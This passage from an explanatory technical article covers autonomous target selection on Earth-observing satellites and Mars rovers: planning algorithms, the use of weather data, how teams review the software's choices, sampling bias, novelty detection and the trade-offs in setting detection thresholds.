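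### The choice as a planning problem

CogniSAT-6 had to choose one strip at a time. A working mission would have to spread a limited number of observations over a much longer path, and so far JPL has studied this mainly in simulation.

Kangaslahti and colleagues divide a simulated flight of 30 to 35 minutes into steps of four seconds. At each step, the planner chooses where to point the instrument and whether to switch it on. Its goal is to make this total as large as possible:

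p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here n is the number of steps, about 450 to 525. For each step, p is 1 if the instrument takes an observation and 0 if it does not, and u is the value of the place where it is pointing. The planner has to obey three limits:

- The p's can add up to no more than 100, which stands for limited storage and energy.
- The instrument can point at most 15 degrees away from straight down.
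- The instrument has to turn to each new target and come to rest before it can observe.

The simulated instrument accelerates its turn at 1.08 degrees per second squared, up to 5.4 degrees per second. It can therefore turn 4.3 degrees in one four-second step, which moves its aim about 38 km along the ground. Observing a target on the far left can put a better one on the right out of reach, so the planner can't judge each step separately.

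This instrument could also turn much faster than CogniSAT-6, covering 50 degrees in about 14 seconds. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025), a study of dynamic targeting for volcanic plumes, acknowledges that highly agile sensors are rare.

### Greedy rules and search

A greedy planner takes the most valuable observation available at each step. The simplest version uses all 100 observations in the first 100 steps, which take less than seven minutes. A more careful version observes only when the best target within reach is better than the average so far.

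The search planner covers ten steps, or 40 seconds, at a time. At each step it evaluates three options: the two most valuable observations within reach, and a longer turn towards something farther away. Checking every sequence of ten choices would mean comparing 59,049 plans, so the planner keeps only the three best partial plans after each step and extends those. This method, called beam search, needs at most 84 evaluations, but it may discard the start of the best plan.

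Kangaslahti and colleagues compared these planners on 19 simulated flights using cloud data and 21 using rainfall data. In the table, 100% is the total that an instrument with perfect foresight could collect if turning took no time, so even the best possible planner might not reach it.

| Planner | Clear ground | Clear ground, favouring cities | Clear ground, with 20 special areas | Storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
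| Fixed downward view | 41.9% | 9.6% | 4.8% | 24.4% |
| Plain greedy | 63.8% | 14.8% | 11.9% | 27.1% |
| Greedy, above average only | 88.2% | 20.4% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Search, observations spread evenly | 97.5% | 49.9% | 44.7% | 47.5% |

Search collected 1.9 to 9.3 times as much value as the fixed view. Its advantage over the careful greedy rule was small when the target was clear ground, which is common enough for a simple rule to keep finding, and much larger when valuable targets were scarce.

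### A planner that learns when to wait

In *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025), Breitfeld, Candela and colleagues trained a planner on stored satellite data. In their simulation, each observation uses 5% of the battery and the satellite recharges by 1% per step, so it can observe only about a fifth of the time. Observing a target earns 1, 10 or 100 points.

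The best version uses Q-learning, which builds a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. The two actions are observing and waiting. A situation consists of the battery charge, which has 101 levels, and six yes-or-no facts: whether each of the three kinds of target is within the instrument's reach, and whether each is visible farther ahead. That makes 101 × 2⁶, or 6,464, situations.

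During training, the program corrects each entry in the table with this formula:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.4 × (reward + 0.99 × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Suppose the old estimate for observing is 50, the observation earns 10, and the best estimate for the next situation is 100. The term in brackets is 10 + 99 − 50 = 59, so the new estimate is 50 + 23.6 = 73.6. After many such corrections, the estimates in the table also account for the later reward lost by observing now. If the battery is low and a storm is visible ahead, waiting may have a higher estimate than observing.

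Breitfeld and colleagues also trained a neural network to copy the choices of an "oracle", a program that knows the whole path in advance. They tested everything on data they had not used for training. Here 100% is the oracle's reward:

| Planner | Clear ground | Storms |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, looking straight down only | 34.6% | 23.3% |
| Greedy, with look-ahead | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Neural network copying the oracle | 95.8% | 91.3% |
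| Q-learning | 98.7% | 94.7% |

Q-learning earned 2.9 times as much reward as the downward view when targeting clear ground and 4.1 times as much when targeting storms. Most of that gain came from looking ahead and pointing, because the greedy planner, which could also do both, earned 2.5 and 3.5 times as much as the downward view. Q-learning earned an average of 13.7% more than the greedy planner.

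The learned planner decides only when to observe. A fixed rule then points the instrument at whichever target of the best kind is closest to straight down. The simulation ignores the time and energy needed to turn, which was the main difficulty on CogniSAT-6. It therefore can't show whether Q-learning would beat beam search on a satellite that turns slowly, and the percentages in the two tables are not comparable.

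### Half an hour's warning from weather satellites

An onboard look-ahead covers only about the next minute, so a planner limited to 100 observations can't tell whether there is a storm twenty minutes ahead. Geostationary weather satellites stay above the same part of the Earth and photograph it every 10 to 15 minutes. In *Leveraging Realtime Meteorological Data for Dynamic Tasking of Agile Earth-Observing Satellites*, Kacker, Chien and colleagues (2025) had already explored using live weather data to direct a satellite. Kangaslahti and colleagues combine such data with the satellite's own look-ahead.

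The planner splits the flight into 40-second blocks, uses the weather data to estimate the total value in each, and divides the 100 observations among the blocks in proportion to their estimated value. When the satellite reaches a block, the planner uses beam search and the onboard look-ahead to choose targets.

The weather data can be fairly rough because they are used only to set how many observations each block gets. In the simulations, the geostationary cloud data matched the onboard data on only about 80% of pixels.

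| Task | Best planner without weather data | With weather data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ground | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Clear ground, favouring cities | 52.0% | 72.8% |
| Clear ground, with 20 special areas | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Storms | 47.5% | 67.2% |

The extra warning raised the total by about 40% for cities and storms, which are clustered and worth far more than their surroundings. It made little difference for ordinary clear ground. For the 20 special areas, the planner with extra warning did slightly worse than one given their locations beforehand.

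### The values that people set

As on the Mars rovers, people decide what counts as a good target. When the task is to photograph the ground, Breitfeld and colleagues give clear sky 100 points and cloud 1 point. For storm hunting, they give the core of a storm 100 points and a place without a storm 1 point. If there is clear ground on the left and a storm on the right, the instrument points left when photographing the ground and right when hunting storms.

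The size of the point values matters as well as their order. For the task that favours cities, Kangaslahti and colleagues set the value of clear ground at 10^(p/10,000 + 1), where p is the number of people per square kilometre. Empty land is worth 10 points, and a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre is worth 1,000, so the planner will choose one clear view of that district over 99 of empty land. The 40% gain is measured in these points, so a scientist who valued the whole surface more evenly would see a smaller benefit.

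People also set how far the instrument may turn. In the simulations, the limit was 15 degrees, which from an altitude of 500 km lets the instrument point up to about 134 km to either side of the satellite's track. It can't observe a storm 200 km from the track, however many points the storm is worth. On CogniSAT-6, the software could choose only from a table of roll angles that people had uploaded.

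## What returned data can and cannot show about the software's choices

People set the software's values and limits beforehand, but they usually learn what it chose only after it has acted. The returned data can help them improve the next run, but contain much more information about the targets the software selected than about those it did not select.

### What people receive

On Opportunity, AEGIS sent back some statistics about the run, the positions of up to ten targets and the extra pictures. Estlin and colleagues note that it did not send the rock outlines it had drawn, because the rover's reports had no room for them. The team could mark these positions on the navigation image, but could not tell whether Rockster had traced a whole rock or only its sunlit half.

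The published examples from Curiosity show more. On source images from sols 1400 to 1660, blue outlines mark the candidates that AEGIS rejected and red ones those it kept, with green for the top-ranked target and orange for the second. This helps people work out why AEGIS passed over a good rock:

- If the rock has a blue outline, a filter removed it.
- If it has a red outline, it lost in the ranking.
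- If it has no outline, Rockster never found it.

People also get the laser data and the telescope's pictures, so they can follow the run from the scene to the measurement.

What Earth Observing-1 returned depended on what its software did with the image. NASA JPL reports that the test flights returned image data, logs from CASPER and SCL, and the classifier's results. At other times, the spacecraft might return only a summary of up to 20 kilobytes. One band of the onboard image, at 256 by 1,024 pixels and one byte per pixel, would take 262 kilobytes, so the summary could not include even one band at full size without heavy compression.

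The small picture in the summary also shows the classifier's labels rather than the original scene. If the classifier mistakes lava for cool ground, the picture shows cool ground. To find the mistake, people need the full image, which the software may already have deleted.

### Who checks the choice

The EO-1 team rehearsed each test flight on a ground copy of the satellite's computers. They then compared the logs from orbit with those from the rehearsal, including how many repairs CASPER had needed and when SCL had sent each command. They examined every inconsistency and updated the software where necessary.

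Comparing logs from the rehearsal and the flight was a good way to find faults in planning and timing. Finding scientific mistakes required someone to look at the image, because a classifier that overlooks faint lava both times will produce matching logs.

Francis and colleagues report that Perseverance's science team regularly discusses AEGIS targets at its meetings. The operations team deals with failed runs. For example, after the sun spoiled a source image, the team began pointing the camera away from the west.

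Neither kind of review can change which observations were made. If SuperCam has measured the wrong rock, the team can measure the right one on the next sol, provided the rover is still there. If CASPER dropped an observation of one volcano to photograph another, the satellite could observe the first volcano on a later pass but could not recover the view it had missed.

### Why missed targets are harder to find

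Wang and colleagues warn that a spectrometer can return data from an unintended target, so a completed measurement does not prove that the instrument measured the right thing. SuperCam's pictures make this fairly easy to check, because they show the laser points on soil when AEGIS picks soil by mistake.

A missed target is one that matched the scientists' interests but that the software did not detect or select. The returned measurement gives no sign of it, so somebody has to search the rest of the source image, which is the work AEGIS was supposed to save. For the 2007 comparison of rock detectors, people marked about 1,000 rocks per navigation image. A reviewer looking for a better rock than the one AEGIS chose would not have to mark them all, but would still have to examine many and judge their scientific value.

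Some missed targets are outside the image, because a navigation camera with a 45-degree view covers only an eighth of the circle around the rover. Others may be in the image but look ordinary. A photograph could not have shown the chlorine in Curiosity's sol 1612 target, and a rock like it could have been among the candidates AEGIS did not select at another stop.

### An example with 10,000 scenes

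Suppose a satellite photographs 10,000 scenes, of which 100 contain an event such as an eruption. Its classifier detects 90% of the events and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other scenes:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If people review all 288 flagged scenes, they will find real events in 90 of them, or 31%. Studying the other 198, which are false alarms, may help them improve the classifier. But the ten missed events are among the 9,712 unflagged scenes, which nobody has examined.

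The flagged scenes can't even show whether the classifier is good at finding events. Suppose there were really 200 events and the classifier detected only 45% of them. It would still flag 90 real events and 196 false alarms. Reviewers would see 286 flagged scenes instead of 288, even though the classifier had missed 110 events instead of 10.

Reviewers could also check a random sample of the other scenes. In a sample of 500, they would find on average about half an event if the classifier had missed 10, and nearly six if it had missed 110. They could therefore tell the good classifier from the bad one, even though they would find very few of the missed events.

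Checking a sample of scenes would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the classifier had missed ten events, there would be about a 59% chance that the sample contained none of them. Finding none would not show that the classifier had missed nothing, because even with 56 missed events, the sample would contain none about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten missed events, reviewers would need to check about 2,500 scenes.

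Reviewers could instead look at scenes that narrowly failed to trigger the classifier. This would probably find more missed events per hour of work. But it would not help with events that look quite unlike what the classifier was built to find, or give a fair estimate of the total number missed.

All of these checks require the unflagged images. EO-1's team still had them after its cloud-filtering test, but in normal operation, images the software had deleted could not be sampled.

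### How a target profile biases the sample

Even if AEGIS works perfectly, a profile that favours pale outcrop gives a sample with more pale rock than the landscape has.

For example, suppose pale outcrop makes up 30% of the exposed rock in an area and dark rock makes up 70%. The pale rock is 60% silica and the dark rock is 45%. The true average silica content is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 45 = 49.5%. If nine out of ten AEGIS targets are pale, the average for the targets is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 45 = 58.5%.

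Measuring more targets with the same profile would not correct this. With a thousand targets instead of ten, the average would just settle closer to 58.5%. Scientists would learn more about the pale rock by aiming more laser points at it, but they would still learn nothing about the dark rock next to it.

Scientists can correct for the difference by estimating the proportion of each kind of rock from images and weighting the measurements to match. Weighting gives the right answer in this example, but it assumes that the dark rocks AEGIS measured are typical of all the dark rocks. AEGIS tends to choose loose rocks where there is little outcrop, so it would rarely measure dark rocks beside good outcrop, and those rocks might differ from the ones it measured.

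Failed runs can add to the bias. AEGIS is more likely to return no target where rocks are small or poorly lit, so those places contribute fewer measurements. Xu and colleagues note that, in general, whether data are missing can depend on how an experiment went and what its outcome was. In one of their examples, two ocean vehicles use chlorophyll measurements to decide where to sample next. Choosing locations this way does not by itself make the resulting map unbiased.

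This matters mainly when scientists want to know how common a certain kind of rock is, and much less when they only want to know whether it is present, as with the silica-rich rock of sol 910.

### People are selective too

Scientists don't choose targets at random either. They look for veins, odd colours and layers that might answer a particular question, and they skip rocks that resemble ones they have already measured. A mission can be very selective even when no software chooses its targets. Images taken from 2006 to 2022 by HiRISE, a camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, cover only 3 to 4% of Mars, according to *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures*.

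Software also has an advantage over human judgment because its criteria are written down. Anyone with the source image, the settings and a copy of the program can rerun a selection from five years ago and see how a different profile would have changed it, which is impossible with a geologist's decision. Azari, Biersteker and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Machine Learning for Planetary Science*, argue that machine learning can reduce bias and make results easier to reproduce, compared with compiling events by eye.

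Human selection is more flexible. A scientist who has asked for pale outcrop can still notice a strange dark rock and change the plan, which AEGIS can't do. People also have less reason to change its settings if they never notice what they are missing.

Having both people and AEGIS choose targets helps only to the extent that their preferences differ. They chose equal numbers of targets on Perseverance's drive to Bright Angel, but people also set the profile that AEGIS uses to select targets, so rocks that the whole team considers dull could be rare in both sets.

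### Measuring some targets at random

The most direct remedy is to choose a few targets at random. Blind targeting comes close to this, but many of its shots land on soil. AEGIS could instead pick at random from the candidates that pass its safety and distance checks. This would sample the rocks Rockster can outline, but not the ones it misses.

If one in ten of Curiosity's 596 AEGIS targets had been chosen at random, that would have been about 60 targets. At the rates JPL reports for preferred material over the first four years, replacing 60 AEGIS choices with blind shots would have lost about 40 preferred targets. Choosing at random from the outlined rocks should lose fewer, because most of those targets would at least be rock.

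Sixty random targets would be enough to find fairly common things that the profile had excluded. If a type of rock made up 5% of the candidates, there would be a 95% chance of measuring at least one. For a type that made up 1%, the chance would be only 45%.

Perseverance can measure up to five targets in one run, so it could measure the top-ranked rock and then a random one if it had enough time and energy. PIXL already combines the two approaches on a smaller scale. It takes a 10-second reading of every point and longer readings of selected points, so scientists who want a fair average of the area can use only the 10-second readings.

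### Looking for unusual rocks

Random sampling is a slow way to find something rare. Another method, novelty detection, looks for things that differ from what the rover has already seen.

AEGIS came from OASIS, a JPL research system that Estlin and colleagues describe as able to react to rocks with novel properties. An earlier paper, *Autonomous onboard traverse science system*, explains that OASIS combined three methods of ranking images for downlink. The first prioritized rocks that matched a set description, the second prioritized unusual rocks, and the third selected a representative sample of the rocks along the route. AEGIS on Opportunity used only the first method.

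A simple novelty detector describes each rock with a few numbers and calculates how far it is from the most similar rock seen before. Suppose the rover has seen four rocks, with sizes and brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 100. Two were large and pale (80 and 85, 75 and 80), and two were small and dark (15 and 20, 10 and 25). It now sees two more:

| New rock | Size | Brightness | Profile score: size + 0.5 × brightness | Distance from the most similar earlier rock |
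|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale slab | 78 | 82 | **119** | 3.6 |
| Dark boulder | 75 | 25 | 87.5 | **55** |

A profile for large, light-colored rocks selects the slab, but the novelty detector selects the boulder because the rover has not imaged a rock that is both large and dark, although neither its size nor its brightness is unusual on its own. Once the boulder is on the list, the next one like it no longer counts as novel.

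Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues proposed choosing targets by novelty in *Novelty-driven onboard targeting for Mars rovers* (2020), because matching targets to a set description is too limited for exploring new places. They meant the method to complement AEGIS by suggesting targets that might not fit the team's current objectives.

*Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target* applied five novelty detectors to 6,630 candidate targets that Rockster found in Curiosity's images from sols 1343 to 2578. AEGIS had considered the same candidates, so the detectors' choices could be compared directly with the targets it chose. Such a test can show that a novelty detector would have chosen a different rock, but usually not whether that rock was chemically interesting. AEGIS had selected only about 250 targets on Curiosity by 2020, so ChemCam had no AEGIS measurement for most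 of the 6,630 candidates.

Some evidence suggests that this approach can find worthwhile targets. Azari and colleagues show examples of a learning program picking out a meteorite and some light-toned material in pictures from Curiosity's colour camera. EO-1 also carried a novelty detector that did not need labelled examples, along with two new cloud detectors. They performed about as well in orbit as in ground tests, or better.

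A novelty detector can choose poor targets because unusual things are often uninteresting. Opportunity's software once chose a cable on the rover's deck, and a novelty detector might well do the same, since a cable looks very different from a rock. A person on the ground can quickly dismiss the cable, but the rover could use the only measurement planned for that afternoon on it.

Novelty detection may therefore be most useful for deciding what people look at first. Azari and colleagues note that scientists may have as little as five hours to decide on a spacecraft's next commands. If software ranks the most unusual images highest, scientists are more likely to spot a missed target while the rover is still nearby.

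### Keeping the original data

Reviewers can reconsider a choice only if they have the data the software used. The rover sends AEGIS's source images to Earth, so people can search them years later with a better program, even though the rover is no longer there to measure what they find.

Some future instruments will produce far too much data to send it all to Earth. The paper on microscopy biosignatures describes software for finding microscopic life on the icy moons of Jupiter and Saturn. One microscope in the test instrument typically records 1,258 megabytes per observation. Sending that much data would take about 82 hours of continuous transmission at 34 kilobits per second, the rate estimated for a proposed mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus. Lossless compression would save only about 13%.

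The paper proposes several rules for software that has to summarise such data:

- Make more than one kind of summary of each observation, using unrelated methods, so that people can compare them.
- Send some of the original data with each summary.
- Include an estimate of the uncertainty.
- When ranking observations, consider how varied they are and what people have already received.
- Tell people enough about the remaining observations for them to request specific ones, and give those requests the highest priority.

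The spacecraft would also keep low-priority data for possible transmission later, which would give people a second chance to find something the software had undervalued, as long as there was enough storage. EO-1's small recorder could not have kept every rejected image for long, but the satellite could have sent down a small random sample of them, leaving less capacity for other observations.

### Whether to loosen the criteria

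Teams can also reduce the number of missed targets by making the software less strict. In the example with 10,000 scenes, suppose that a looser threshold raises the detection rate from 90% to 98% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%:

| | Strict | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 90 | 98 |
| Events missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 198 | 990 |
| Share of flagged scenes that are real | 31% | 9% |

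The looser threshold finds eight more events, but people have to handle 800 more flagged scenes. Both thresholds are much better than sending random images, only 1% of which would contain an event. Azari and colleagues similarly argue that even imperfect detection software will increase the share of valuable observations sent to Earth.

Whether the extra events are worth it depends on what the software does after a detection. If it only sends a small summary, 800 more may be acceptable. If it schedules another image each time, false alarms will displace hundreds of observations that people had requested. AEGIS usually has time for only one or two targets, so a bad choice can take the place of a good one.

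Looser criteria also make the results less predictable. The team has to choose the instrument's settings before AEGIS runs, which is easier when the team knows roughly what kind of rock to expect. Keeping the same criteria also lets scientists compare one stop with the next. If AEGIS targets pale outcrop at every stop, a change in the chemistry probably reflects a change in the outcrop rather than a change in the selection.

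For rovers, the better compromise is probably to keep the profile strict for most targets and set aside a small, fixed share for random or unusual ones. The safety checks would still apply, the main series of measurements would stay consistent, and scientists would know which group each target belonged to. The case for erring toward keeping data is stronger for software that can delete images, because an image of an eruption can't be recovered once deleted, whereas a false alarm only takes up storage for a while.
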